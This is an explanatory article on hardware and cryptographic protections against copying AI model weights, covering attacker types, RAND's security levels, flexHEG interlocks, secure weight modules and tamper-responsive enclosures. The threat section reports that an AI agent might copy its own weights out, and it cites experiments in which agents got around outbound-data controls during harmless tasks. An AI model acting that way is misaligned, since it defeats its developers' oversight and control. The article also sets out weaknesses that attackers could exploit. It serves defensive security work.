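# Hardware controls on copying AI model weights, and encrypted protocols for authorised transfers

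## What does it take to copy a model, and where could hardware stop it?

Hardware controls on copying AI model weights are chips, enclosures and network devices meant to stop anyone from duplicating a trained AI model without its owner's permission. The weights are the numbers a model learned in training. They are stored in a file, and anyone who copies that file has, for most purposes, the model. AI companies already guard these files with access rules, monitoring and encryption, which depend largely on software working correctly and staff behaving as they should. Hardware controls move part of the job into devices that software cannot override. Encrypted protocols are for authorised transfers, in which the owner wants to send the weights, but only to a machine whose identity has been verified. Some of this hardware is on sale, but much of the rest exists only in design papers from 2025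 and 2026.

### What the file is worth

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers and multiplies them by large tables of other numbers, called weights, layer after layer, until it produces a probability for each possible next piece of a word (a "token"). The architecture, which is separate from the weights, is the number of layers and how they connect. Training sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps over an enormous body of text, and it is the expensive part. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND whose vocabulary later work has largely adopted, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

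A thief avoids the cost of producing the weights. According to RAND, running a stolen model then requires only computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture. RAND put the price of the computing power in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. An attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, and it is harder to keep secret than the weights because it is small and many engineers need to know it. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND study, adds some machine-learning skill to these requirements but regards them all as minor next to producing the weights. That seems right for a state or a large company, but it somewhat understates the difficulty for a lone hacker, who would have to buy or rent a server full of accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such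 as data-centre GPUs) to run a very large model.

Someone who has a copy of the weights can also escape the limits that the developer placed on the model's use. A company that serves a model over the internet can monitor queries and cut off a customer, but those controls are not part of the weights file. Training can also teach a model to refuse certain requests. These refusals are stored in the weights, but whoever holds the weights can remove them with further training ("fine-tuning"). *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on relatively few examples removed the safeguards and left the capabilities intact. Someone with only chat access can sometimes trick a model into a bad answer, but cannot make a permanently unrestricted copy and pass it on.

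When Rodriguez raised the objection that a stolen model ages quickly, Nevo answered that how much this matters depends on what the thief wants. In a race between countries, the theft might still be worth years of progress, although the lead would fade. If the worry is that somebody will use the model to do something terrible, it makes no difference that the developer has a better one six months later.

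The owner also cannot take a copy back. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It bases this count on two press reports, one about a Meta language model in March 2023 and the other about a Mistral model in January 2024. Once a model is public, guarding the remaining copies serves no purpose.

Hardware has a better chance of protecting a model's weights than most of an AI company's other secrets, because the weights are a single object with up to a trillion numbers, too many for anyone to memorise. The know-how behind a model is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that some of it can be leaked in a brief conversation. Controls on copying the weights don't by themselves prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a new model to imitate the old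 one's outputs without obtaining its weights.

### One terabyte

The running example is a model with one trillion weights (also called parameters), each stored in one byte, which makes a file of one trillion bytes, or 1 TB. Storing each weight in two bytes would double the file size, and rounding each to half a byte would halve it, usually with some loss of quality. One trillion weights is a realistic size. Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk* (2026) gives that figure for Mistral Large 4, which the French company announced in October 2026. Mistral lists the model as open-weight, meaning that it releases the weights for others to use.

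The time needed to copy a model depends on the slowest link the data must cross. At 100 gigabytes per second, which connections inside AI servers can reach, a terabyte of weights moves in 10 seconds. A network connection of 1 gigabit per second carries 125 megabytes per second, so the same copy takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it would take about 93 days.

These figures show why RAND treats size as an advantage for the defender, since a terabyte leaving a building is easier to notice or slow down than a page of text. But the advantage is narrow. A ten-second transfer ends before a human guard can react, and a 2.2-hour transfer can finish overnight. A fingernail-sized memory card can also carry 1 TB out without using a network.

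The number of places that hold a copy matters as much as speed, because a secure chip does not protect a second copy on a laptop. According to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, developers still sometimes keep weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, but will probably confine them increasingly to data centres. RAND recommends this confinement even at a fairly low security level.

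### What encryption covers, and what it leaves open

Model weights can be at rest, in transit or in use. Weights at rest are stored on a disk. Weights in transit are moving over a cable, for example from a storage server to an accelerator or from one site to another. Weights in use are held in an accelerator's memory while it computes with them.

Ordinary encryption protects model weights well when they are stored on disks or sent over cables. Symmetric encryption uses a single secret key, commonly 32 bytes long, to both scramble the file and restore it. Without the key, the file is unreadable. The method is fast enough for bulk data, and the owner has to guard only the 32-byte key instead of a terabyte of weights. But anyone who keeps a copy of the scrambled file and gets the key years later can recover the model.

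Symmetric encryption requires the sender and recipient to have the same key, but anyone who intercepts that key unencrypted can decrypt the data. Public-key encryption avoids this problem by using two mathematically linked keys. The recipient publishes one and keeps the other private, and only the private key can decrypt what a sender encrypts with the public key. Because public-key encryption is slow, systems use it only to set up a temporary symmetric key, called the session key, which then encrypts the data being transferred.

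A digital signature uses a key pair to show who vouched for a message and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not keep the message secret. The holder of the private key computes a short number from the message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the number came from that private key and from exactly that message.

None of this protects weights in use, and a model that serves customers is in use all day. An accelerator needs the actual numbers to multiply with, so the weights must be decrypted first, and anything that can read the memory holding them can then read the weights. Gekker and colleagues describe this as the gap that older security methods cannot close. Schemes for computing directly on encrypted numbers exist, but they are so far much too slow for models of this size.

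The usual defence is to keep decrypted weights only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of a processor whose memory the machine's own operating system and administrator cannot read. Depending on the product, the processor encrypts that memory with a key that never leaves the chip, blocks outside reads, or does both. Running a workload inside TEEs is called confidential computing.

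Attestation lets a distant owner check that a TEE is real, without which the TEE would be of little use to them. An attestation is a statement, signed by a key in the hardware, identifying the device and the software it is running. The manufacturer fixes a private key in the chip, called the device identity key, and vouches for the matching public key. As the chip starts up, it computes a fingerprint of the software it loads, a short number that changes if a single bit of that software changes. The owner sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can replay an old answer, and gets back a signed statement containing the fingerprint and the random number. The owner checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of approved software before sending, for example, the key to an encrypted copy of the weights. Sending a key after these checks is called attested key release.

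Attestation provides a fairly narrow guarantee. If the approved software has a flaw, the weights can leak through it even though the attestation is accurate. Anyone who extracts the device identity key can sign any attestation they like on a machine with no protection.

### Who is trying to copy it

How much these controls help depends on who the attacker is and where they attack from. Four types of attacker are worth distinguishing, though they overlap in practice.

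An **outside intruder** starts with no access and has to break in over the network, through a supplier or by physically entering a site. RAND lists 38 methods of stealing weights or getting closer to them, and says that attackers have used the vast majority in the real world. Nevo's example of a supplier attack is the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019. The attackers got into SolarWinds' software update mechanism, and 18,000 organisations downloaded the compromised updates. The attackers picked more than 200 of these organisations for closer attention, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and had about 14 months of undetected access. The updates looked legitimate, and a signature check will not catch malicious code that arrives through the supplier's own channel.

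The **insider** already has permission to read the weights. Nevo imagines a company that gives 50 employees full read access and is 98 per cent sure that each one won't leak them. If the employees decide independently, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, so a leak is more likely than not. The 98 per cent figure is illustrative, but Nevo doubts that any chief executive could honestly name 50 people they are that sure of.

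The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the number must fall to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND softens the dispute by separating the ability to use the weights from the ability to read them. Most staff need to send the model inputs and get outputs, or to run an approved training job. Very few need a command that copies the file, and a device that doesn't offer one reduces how far staff must be trusted.

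An **operator who owns the machine** is harder to stop. The operator may be a cloud company, a customer running the model on their own premises, or a government that has taken over the building (RAND's list of attack methods includes a military takeover). The operator controls the operating system, the power supply and the room, and can open the case and attach probes without interruption. Encrypting the weights in storage and in transit does not stop the operator if the machine must hold them decrypted to run the model. That would require protection that works even when the attacker has physical possession of the chip.

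Finally, **the model itself** might act through its host to copy its weights. AI agents now write and run code inside the networks of the companies that build them, and one might try to send its own weights elsewhere, either because an attacker has manipulated it or because its training left it with aims that nobody intended. Gekker and colleagues note that such an agent combines an insider's broad access with the ability to act at a scale usually associated with outsiders. They also cite experiments in which agents on harmless tasks got around controls on outgoing data that were in their way, though nobody had told them to attack anything. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) classes a model that tries to copy itself out as a distinct form of insider threat, but its first draft contains no measures specific to that threat and relies on the overlap with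 defences against states. Unlike a human insider, a model cannot pull out a disk or plug in a cable unless it persuades a person to do so, which makes a physical limit on a cable a more promising barrier against it than another layer of software.

### How much security is enough

RAND sorts attackers by resources and defines five security levels to match. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

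| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the protections for weights that it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Encryption of stored weights, on a best-effort basis |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic efforts by professionals | Storage on servers only; encryption in transit |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Access only through interfaces that make copying difficult |
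| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Confidential computing; output limits that hardware enforces |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; formal verification of key hardware |

The SL5 attacker is far more capable than those at the other levels. Thiergart and colleagues describe an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with a state's infrastructure and a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND says only that an SL5 system could "plausibly be claimed" to thwart most such operations, and in 2024 it judged the level not yet achievable. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft standard, wants AI companies to have the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029.

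RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought that no system could ever seriously hinder an SL5 attacker. The levels are best read as a rough shared way to describe how strong an attacker is, and RAND says that they are not a compliance standard.

The case for hardware becomes pressing at SL4. From there on, RAND no longer accepts software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the critical points, and wants the assumptions on which everything else rests built into dedicated devices. Four approaches try to do this:

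- Confidential computing, which chip makers and cloud companies already sell in some forms, keeps the decrypted weights inside TEEs and releases the key only to machines that pass attestation.
- A sealed container with an interlock, so far a proposal, puts the accelerators in an enclosure that reveals or reacts to tampering and sends all their traffic through a single firewall component.
- A secure weight module, which Gekker and colleagues think is probably several years from production, would store the weights and do all the computation on them inside one sealed device with no command for exporting them.
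- A limited outbound data rate, which the draft SL5 standard applies at the edge of an isolated zone called the Weight Enclave, makes the exit physically too narrow for a file of this size to leave in any useful time, even if every other protection has failed.

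## How does a firewall inside a sealed container block copying?

The fullest design for a sealed container with an interlock came from work on verifying AI treaties. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) look for a way for rival states to check what each other's AI chips are doing without learning each other's secrets. They propose a device called flexHEG that controls everything entering and leaving an accelerator. Such a device could also keep a model's weights from leaving, and Petrie and Aarne list protection against theft among its uses. The design is a proposal without a working interlock.

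### The container, the interlock and the guarantee processor

The container encloses the accelerator and its memory. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the overview volume of the same project, puts all of the chip's memory inside. This matters because the decrypted weights are stored there whenever the model runs. One container can hold a single accelerator or many. It must also reveal or react to attempts to open it, since an attacker who could probe the memory would not need to get past the interlock.

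The interlock sits on the only route to and from the accelerator, so all incoming data and instructions and all outgoing results pass through it. The guarantee processor holds the rules on what may leave and controls the encryption engine's keys. It can read the data waiting in a buffer, and the engine then encrypts whatever the rules allow out. An earlier sketch of the idea, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), used "interlock" to mean a check on instructions, in which code would have to pass through a compliance processor before the accelerator could load it. The check on outgoing data matters more for preventing copying.

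It makes sense to give the rules their own processor because accelerators are complicated and their makers keep the designs secret, so an outsider has little hope of establishing everything the chip does. The interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box because it only has to control what crosses the boundary. The guarantee processor can be small and simple enough for its designers to publish the whole design, which auditors could then compare with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to install three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, run the same instructions on all of them and follow the majority result.

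A small processor also makes it more realistic to prove that its software has no exploitable flaws. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), one of the originators of the idea, says that a project run from 2013 to 2017 by DARPA, the American military research agency, produced software completely free of exploitable bugs. He is less sure about physical and electromagnetic attacks. Even for software, a proof covers only the properties that somebody specified, so it would not correct a badly written export rule.

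The processor's minimum size depends on what it has to check. Petrie and Aarne would like it to have about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, enough to double-check the work of one of the chip's 192 processing blocks. That is a lot for a device whose main advantage is simplicity, but they want the power mainly for verifying which computations the accelerator has run. A processor that only had to check destinations and manage keys could probably be much smaller.

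*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such proposals, describes a single enclosed guarantee processor as easier to harden physically but also as a single point of failure. An attacker who takes it over controls both the rules and the keys.

### A request to export the file

Two proposals suggest what would happen if an engineer wanted to move the 1 TB model to a second data centre. Petrie and Aarne describe a procedure for linking sealed devices. Petrie and colleagues propose that a model trained with more than a set amount of computing may never go to a device that lacks the same protections.

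The engineer's software names the file and the identity number of the receiving device. The guarantee processor looks up that device's public key, either in a local table or by asking an outside approval service, and checks the request against the rule. The receiving device is another sealed accelerator on the approved list, so the processor generates a session key, loads it into the interlock's encryption engine and sends the other device a copy that only that device can decrypt. The interlock then encrypts the weights as the accelerator sends them out. At 100 GB/s, the speed of the fastest network cards that Petrie and Aarne discuss, the one-terabyte transfer takes 10 seconds. Anyone tapping the cable gets only encrypted data. The receiving interlock decrypts the stream inside its own container, so the weights are never readable outside a sealed container.

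Now suppose the same engineer, or someone using the engineer's password, names a laptop instead. The laptop has no entry in the table, so the guarantee processor finds no public key for it and loads no session key, and the interlock passes nothing on. Administrator rights over the host computer would not help, as long as the table and the rule are stored in the guarantee processor. Changing them requires an update with valid digital signatures, and Petrie and Aarne allow for designs in which several parties must sign.

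The rule can let some data leave the container. For example, the owner could let the interlock write an encrypted backup to an ordinary disk, since only an approved device can decrypt the backup.

Checking where data is going is easier than checking what it contains. A model that serves customers must send answers to people who have no sealed container, and a piece of the weights file can look much like any other string of numbers. Someone who controls the accelerator's software could split the file and send out the pieces labelled as answers, and an interlock that checks only the label would let them through.

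Petrie and Aarne discuss several ways to verify what an accelerator is doing, mostly with treaties in mind, and some of them would apply here. In the most ambitious, the software declares each operation as the accelerator performs it, and the guarantee processor recalculates a random sample to catch false declarations. They say this needs significant research before it could be deployed. The logs would also be large. They estimate that each accelerator would generate about 10 KB of declarations per second, so a cluster of 100,000 would generate 1 GB per second. A simpler method restricts developers to a short list of commands, none of which sends weights out in readable form. This is easier to check, but developers would have to fit their work to the list. Capping the total amount of readable data that leaves the container would help with either method, although it cannot eliminate leaks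 while the model is still answering questions.

### Four places to put it

Petrie and Aarne consider putting the interlock on the accelerator's die (its piece of silicon), on a chiplet (a separate small chip beside the die), in the memory, or in a separate component on the network. The closer the interlock is to the circuits that do the accelerator's arithmetic, the more data it has to handle. In an H100, the Nvidia chip they use for their figures, about 3 TB moves to and from memory every second. NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between accelerators, carries 900 GB/s. PCIe, the general-purpose connection through which data reaches the wider network, carries 128 GB/s.

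These rates belong to the links, so the table's second column is an inference from which link an interlock in each position would guard.

| Place | Data rate to handle | Can it go into existing machines? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the die | 900 GB/s at the NVLink edge, up to 3 TB/s if it also guards memory | No | Only the chip's designer can add it |
| Chiplet beside the die | Much the same as on the die | No | Space next to the die is scarce, and the layout affects memory speed |
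| In the memory | About 3 TB/s | No | Current memory has little or no programmable logic |
| In the network card | About 100 GB/s for a fast card | Yes | It does not cover traffic between accelerators over NVLink |

The die is the most secure of the four positions. Signals that never leave the chip are harder for an attacker to alter, and nobody can divert a batch of accelerators from the factory before the guard is added. Dalrymple expects future processors to have the compliance processor on the same die, much as Intel's processors already contain a separate management engine. However, this option is slow. Petrie and Aarne guess that it would take one to four years to add the changes to all leading accelerator designs. They then use an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that an older generation of chips stays useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after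 a new one arrives. The two ranges add up to 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work until protected chips displace the others.

Memory is worth considering as a later location for the interlock because it already holds the readable weights. Every leading accelerator also needs the same kind of high-bandwidth memory, and major manufacturers, including Samsung, are trying to add processing to it. But the interlock would have to keep up with a higher data rate there than anywhere else.

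### Why the network card is the favoured retrofit

A network card connects a server to the rest of the data centre, so data travelling between them must pass through it. Modern cards contain programmable processors and can encrypt passing data at 800 gigabits (100 GB) per second. They are typically simpler than a server's main processor, which gives an attacker less to exploit. A data-centre operator can also fit a card from a different manufacturer without redesigning the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne conclude that the network card is the most promising component for outsiders to modify. Petrie and colleagues likewise imagine an early version in which a custom card acts as the guarantee processor for a whole server or a small group of servers.

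The module that operators use to manage a server remotely is easier to replace. It can collect useful readings, such as power use, but it is not on the main data path. An attacker could more easily feed it false readings, and it could not block a file transfer.

An interlock in a network card can control only the traffic that passes through that card. Petrie and Aarne use the example of Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell accelerators that exchange data over NVLink, through switches inside the rack. Network cards connect the rack to other racks. A separate "frontend" network leads to the internet and to storage, including the storage for snapshots of the weights, and a third network lets staff monitor the hardware. An interlock in the cards between racks would miss the NVLink traffic and both of the other networks. The container would therefore have to enclose everything that NVLink joins,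 probably the whole rack, and every remaining exit would have to be removed or given its own interlock. Today's servers have several data paths, so designers would still have to make the interlock "the only data path".

Retrofitting also has weaknesses. An attacker can detach an added part more easily than one built into the chip. The guarantee processor could use the card to read the accelerator's memory directly, but a sophisticated attacker may be able to fake those readings as they pass through other components. As of April 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing mode also blocked outside devices from reading the memory this way. Cloud companies have their own network protocols and encryption hardware, which Petrie and Aarne expect would be possible but costly to replace.

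The best evidence that a card can do this sort of work comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which runs its cloud servers with in-house cards and chips called Nitro. AWS says that Nitro cards control the system and its input and output independently of the main board, where the customer's programs run. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes the card in charge, the Nitro Controller, as the trusted interface between the server and the network, and says it also controls the firmware on the other components. AWS says the keys for encrypting network traffic and storage exist in readable form only in a Nitro card's protected memory. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that during normal operation, Nitro's components never start a connection to the outside, but wait for commands and answer through a fixed set of interfaces.

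Amazon says this protection extends to AI hardware. AWSInsider (2024) quotes the company as saying that none of its employees has any mechanism for reaching the data that customers send to an accelerator, whether the server contains GPUs or Amazon's own Inferentia and Trainium chips. AWS (2026) cites a 2023 review by the security firm NCC Group that, in Amazon's summary, affirmed all of these claims.

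Nitro is a strong precedent for the card's position, because it shows that a large cloud company can put a security card between its servers and the network and run a business that way. It is a weaker precedent for the card's rules. Nitro keeps Amazon's staff and other customers away from a customer's data, while an interlock against copying must stop programs that are allowed to use the weights from sending them somewhere else.

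### What the encryption would cost

Few buyers would want an interlock that slowed the accelerator badly, so Petrie and Aarne estimate how much work the encryption involves. They assume AES-GCM, a common standard with two parts. AES turns a key and a counter into a stream of random-looking bytes, which the engine combines with the data. Because this stream does not depend on the data, hardware can prepare it in advance and add almost no delay. GCM produces a check value that lets the recipient detect any alteration. A well-known weakness of the method is that if the engine ever uses the same starting number twice with the same key, an attacker may be able to work out secrets that protect the whole stream.

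With a 256-bit key, AES puts the data through 14 rounds of about four operations each, which Petrie and Aarne approximate as 50 operations per byte. They add 25 more for the check value, making 75. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 simple integer operations per second. Encryption would therefore need a share of the chip's capacity equal to the number of bytes per second, times 75, divided by 1.98 × 10^15.

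| Link | Bytes per second | Operations per second to encrypt it | Share of an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 billion | 9.6 trillion | about 0.5% |
| NVLink | 900 billion | 67.5 trillion | about 3% |
| Memory | 3 trillion | 225 trillion | about 11% |

The paper's printed formula for PCIe mistakenly repeats the memory rate of 3,000 GB/s, which would give 11 per cent, but the printed result of 0.5 per cent fits the correct rate of 128 GB/s. A single encrypted export of the 1 TB model takes 75 trillion operations, or about 0.04 seconds of an H100's full capacity. Encrypting the constant traffic between accelerators that work on the same model takes far more computation.

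These percentages are order-of-magnitude estimates of the extra power and circuitry needed. The 1.98 × 10^15 figure is a peak rate for the arithmetic that the chip does best, and encryption is a different kind of work. However, the interlock would ideally have its own encryption hardware, which could encrypt more efficiently without using the accelerator.

The overhead of encryption depends heavily on what the container encloses. If the memory is inside, as Petrie and colleagues want, nobody has to encrypt the traffic between chip and memory to keep it from outsiders, so the 11 per cent no longer applies. If the container encloses a whole rack, NVLink stays inside as well, and the remaining overhead is closer to the 0.5 per cent. Petrie and Aarne guess that the industry would typically accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent, or 5 per cent to satisfy regulations. Encrypting NVLink would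 fit within the 5 per cent limit but not the lower one.

They also describe a less demanding fallback. If the interlock cannot keep up with the data, the devices check the authenticity of only a random sample. This would help an inspector find out which machines are working together, but it would not protect against theft, because the data would travel unencrypted.

The estimate seems about right, judging by later hardware. NVIDIA now offers encrypted NVLink among up to eight Blackwell accelerators, and reports that they run models at up to 98 per cent of their normal speed with confidential computing switched on. This is NVIDIA's own best-case figure, but it is consistent with the loss of a few per cent that the arithmetic predicts.

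### How far the design has got

The 2024 memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne could cite only one flexHEG prototype, which measures an accelerator's power use from the outside and does not sit on its data path. They proposed a programme costing $10 million to $100 million, including 10 to 40 person-years to design an open-source guarantee processor, and thought that deployment could follow in two to four years if the parts proved easy to fit into modern servers. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait for the chip makers. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) reports that hardware mechanisms for enforcing rules are still largely policy proposals rather than designs engineers could build.

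That verdict is a little harsh on the network-card version, whose main components already exist: fast cards with encryption engines, small open-source security processors, and Nitro as a working example of a card in the right place. It still lacks a container suited to hot, high-power accelerators and rules that can distinguish weights from legitimate output. Nobody has shown that the complete system works under attack.

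### A module with no export command

The interlock design has a guarded channel through which the weights could leave. The secure weight module (SWM) would remove that channel, so once the owner had loaded the weights, the device would only accept inputs and return answers.

Gekker and colleagues describe a sealed device whose chip would have two strictly separate areas of memory, a write-once store for the weights and another area for inputs, intermediate results and outputs. Only fixed pathways connect the two, and these are meant to keep the weights themselves from reaching the area that outputs leave from. The accelerator has only the few instructions needed to run a language model, and no general command that could read out part of the store. The device has no operating system or driver software for an attacker to take over. A separate monitor raises a fault if the chip executes an invalid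 operation.

Further measures deal with indirect leaks. For example, different parts of the chip would take scheduled turns using shared connections, so that the timing of one part's activity reveals nothing about another's data. But the model's answers depend on its weights, so a patient attacker can use the answers to learn something about the weights or to train an imitation. Gekker and colleagues regard limiting this leakage as an unsolved problem and want a way of querying the module that caps how fast information can escape.

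Their main argument for the SWM is that it has fewer parts to attack. They argue that even the most advanced systems based on trusted execution environments rely on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. The SWM would replace that stack with one single-purpose device. A simpler device should also be easier to verify formally, that is, to prove mathematically that no sequence of permitted commands can make it release its weights. They consider such a proof likely impractical for a general-purpose accelerator with billions of transistors.

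The argument is persuasive within its scope, but the simple design has drawbacks. The proposed accelerator can run a model but cannot train one, so the weights must first exist somewhere else, and the training site remains a target. Most developers also want to revise their models often, and it is unclear how they would load a new version into a write-once store. The 1 TB model would need at least 13 modules if each had the 80 GB of memory in an H100, and the modules would have to exchange intermediate results over encrypted links. They would therefore need some of the same machinery as the interlock design, although the links between them would carry no weights.

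Gekker and colleagues set a target of less than 10 per cent lost performance, and expect the bottleneck to be the new accelerator itself more than its security features. The hardest part commercially may be that an SWM developer would have to produce a chip that comes close to the best accelerators on the market, and then put it in a container that resists attacks by the most capable states. Banks and governments already use sealed devices to guard cryptographic keys, but these do far less computing.

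The SWM ranked eighth for importance, and confidential computing fourth, among the priorities that Gekker and colleagues drew from more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society. The ranking reflects what those people thought most worth working on. Nobody has built an SWM yet, and the ranking is little evidence of whether one can be built to specification.

A still more drastic idea is to build the weights into the circuitry. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), which makes a "physical moat" argument, describes chips whose manufacturer permanently burns a model into the transistors. This leaves no weights file on the machine to copy, but every new version of the model needs a new chip.

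## What stops someone from opening the container?

The interlock and the secure weight module control only what leaves a container through its proper exits. The container itself has to stop someone from cutting through its wall and probing the memory, even if that person owns the building and has months to work.

Engineers can choose from three kinds of protection. Seals and cameras leave a record that somebody opened the container. Meshes and sensors detect a break-in as it happens and trigger a response. The newest kind generates the key that decrypts the data inside from the physical properties of the container's wall, so damage to the wall destroys the key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker has the skill and budget to defeat. Nobody has publicly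 shown that any container for AI accelerators meets that definition.

### Seals and cameras

A tamper-evident seal is hard to open and restore without leaving marks. Nuclear inspectors use these seals together with round-the-clock cameras. Petrie and Aarne think both would be fairly simple to adapt to data centres, most of which already have such cameras. They estimate that a version operators could deploy within one to three years would take 2 to 10 person-years of work. A simple seal needs no battery, but a camera needs power and somebody to check the recordings.

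A broken seal has no effect until an inspector looks at it, and by then the thief has a copy that the owner cannot take back. Petrie and Aarne argue that an attacker would struggle to tamper with a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without being noticed. Their argument is good for a treaty, where cheating is useful only on a large scale, but weaker for protecting weights, because a thief needs only one complete copy. Seals can also fail outright, and Petrie and Aarne mention Cold War designs that attackers can apparently defeat. Seals are most likely to deter those who fear discovery, such as an employee or a cloud company with a reputation to lose.

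Inspection is more useful before the weights arrive, when the owner wants to know whether anyone altered the hardware on its way from the factory. The draft SL5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues calls for physical inspection of critical components before first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.

### Meshes and sensors

A tamper-responsive container has a fine conductor winding through its walls. A circuit inside continuously measures the conductor's resistance or its capacitance (its ability to hold electric charge). A drill that cuts or disturbs the conductor changes the reading, and if the change passes a set threshold, the circuit triggers the tamper response. Petrie and Aarne put the reaction time of such active sensing at around one to a few milliseconds.

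Another way to monitor the whole interior is with radio waves. A transmitter sends them around the inside of the container, and a receiver measures how they reflect. Opening the wall or inserting a tool changes the reflections. Petrie and Aarne cite a prototype that had been tested only with metal probes, so it was unclear how well the method would detect a glass or plastic one.

Detecting attacks that leave the wall intact requires other sensors. A brief disturbance of the supply voltage can make a chip skip a security check, and chilling memory makes it keep its contents longer after the power goes off. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest also measuring voltage, radiation, laser light, temperature and how fast the temperature changes. They would let several sensors trigger the response independently, so that defeating one part would not disable the whole system.

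These protections have to keep working when the machine is unplugged, or an attacker could unplug it before opening the container. The usual solution is a battery. Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022) write in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* that a battery shortens the device's working life and makes it more sensitive to its surroundings. O'Gara and colleagues consider supplying power even while the chips are being shipped. A container could do without the battery if it held no readable secrets while switched off, but an ordinary device identity key has to remain stored when the power is off.

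Even a perfect mesh does not stop signals from passing through the wall. A chip's power use and radio emissions can reveal something about the data it is processing, so Thiergart and colleagues also want shielded racks around the machines that handle protected weights.

### A wall that generates the key

No two manufactured objects are exactly alike, even from the same production line. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a component with tiny, uncontrollable differences that a circuit can measure and turn into a secret number. Many chips already use their memory cells this way, which keeps a key hidden while the chip is off but does not reveal whether somebody has opened the box around the chip. An enclosure PUF measures the wall of the box instead.

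Garb and colleagues analysed measurements from 50 films that wrap around a circuit board and 115 covers that protect only its top or bottom. The wraparound film measures 18.5 by 9 centimetres and is about 0.3 millimetres thick. It contains two layers of 16 copper tracks each, and the tracks are 0.1 millimetres wide. The tracks in one layer cross those in the other, and each crossing acts as a capacitor. The circuit compares two neighbouring crossings at a time, which cancels out differences that affect the whole film. Measuring eight pairs of tracks in one layer against each of the 16 tracks in the other gives 128 values.

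To create the key, the device measures the container's wall, sorts each value into one of several ranges and combines the results. It uses this key to encrypt its other keys, then erases it. Each time the machine starts, the device measures the wall again and regenerates the key. No readable key exists while the power is off, so the container needs no battery. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) lists being able to switch the device off completely as an advantage over older designs.

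A hole 0.3 millimetres wide in the film destroys two tracks. Garb and colleagues estimate that this removes 80 of the film's 560 bits of unpredictability, enough to alter the key the device next generates. Heat is a problem because it also changes the measurements. On the researchers' scale, random noise typically moves a value by 129 points, and the natural variation between covers is about 2,241 points. Temperature changes moved most values by up to 700 points, and at 60°C the largest shift from the 20°C reading was 1,500, about two-thirds of that natural variation.

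The device needs error correction to recover the same key at different temperatures. But correction strong enough to remove the effects of heat may also remove the effects of drilling, and the device would then generate the right key even after an attacker had drilled through its wall. Garb and colleagues designed a code that corrects ordinary disturbances but leaves an attacker who has drilled through the film without enough information to recover the key. In simulations based on their measurements, the attacker still had to guess the equivalent of a 100-bit number, out of a 306-bit secret, which is far too many possibilities to try. This is a good result against one kind of attack on a small container, but an AI accelerator produces much more heat, and its temperature changes with its workload.

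The other limitation is speed. Reading all 128 values takes about 50 milliseconds, and Petrie and Aarne warn that the full procedure for generating a key might take seconds. If the device checked the wall only at start-up, it would not detect someone drilling through it an hour later. O'Gara and colleagues describe a combined design in which the measuring circuit switches to continuous monitoring once the machine is running. If it detects damage, it deletes the key and any decrypted data. An attacker who cut the power to stop the monitoring would gain little, because the regenerated key would also be lost.

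In theory, this combination suits model weights best, because it needs no battery when off and can react quickly when on. It is still vulnerable at start-up, when the key passes along wires and through temporary storage inside the chip. An attacker with very fine probes or a laser might read it then. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the parts so that an attacker can't reach those wires without first destroying the wall that generates the key.

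### Erasing the keys or destroying the chip

To prevent copying, the container only has to erase its contents when someone breaks in. The encrypted weights on disk are useless without their key. The owner can keep another copy of the weights and key elsewhere, so a break-in would cause some downtime but the owner would still have the model.

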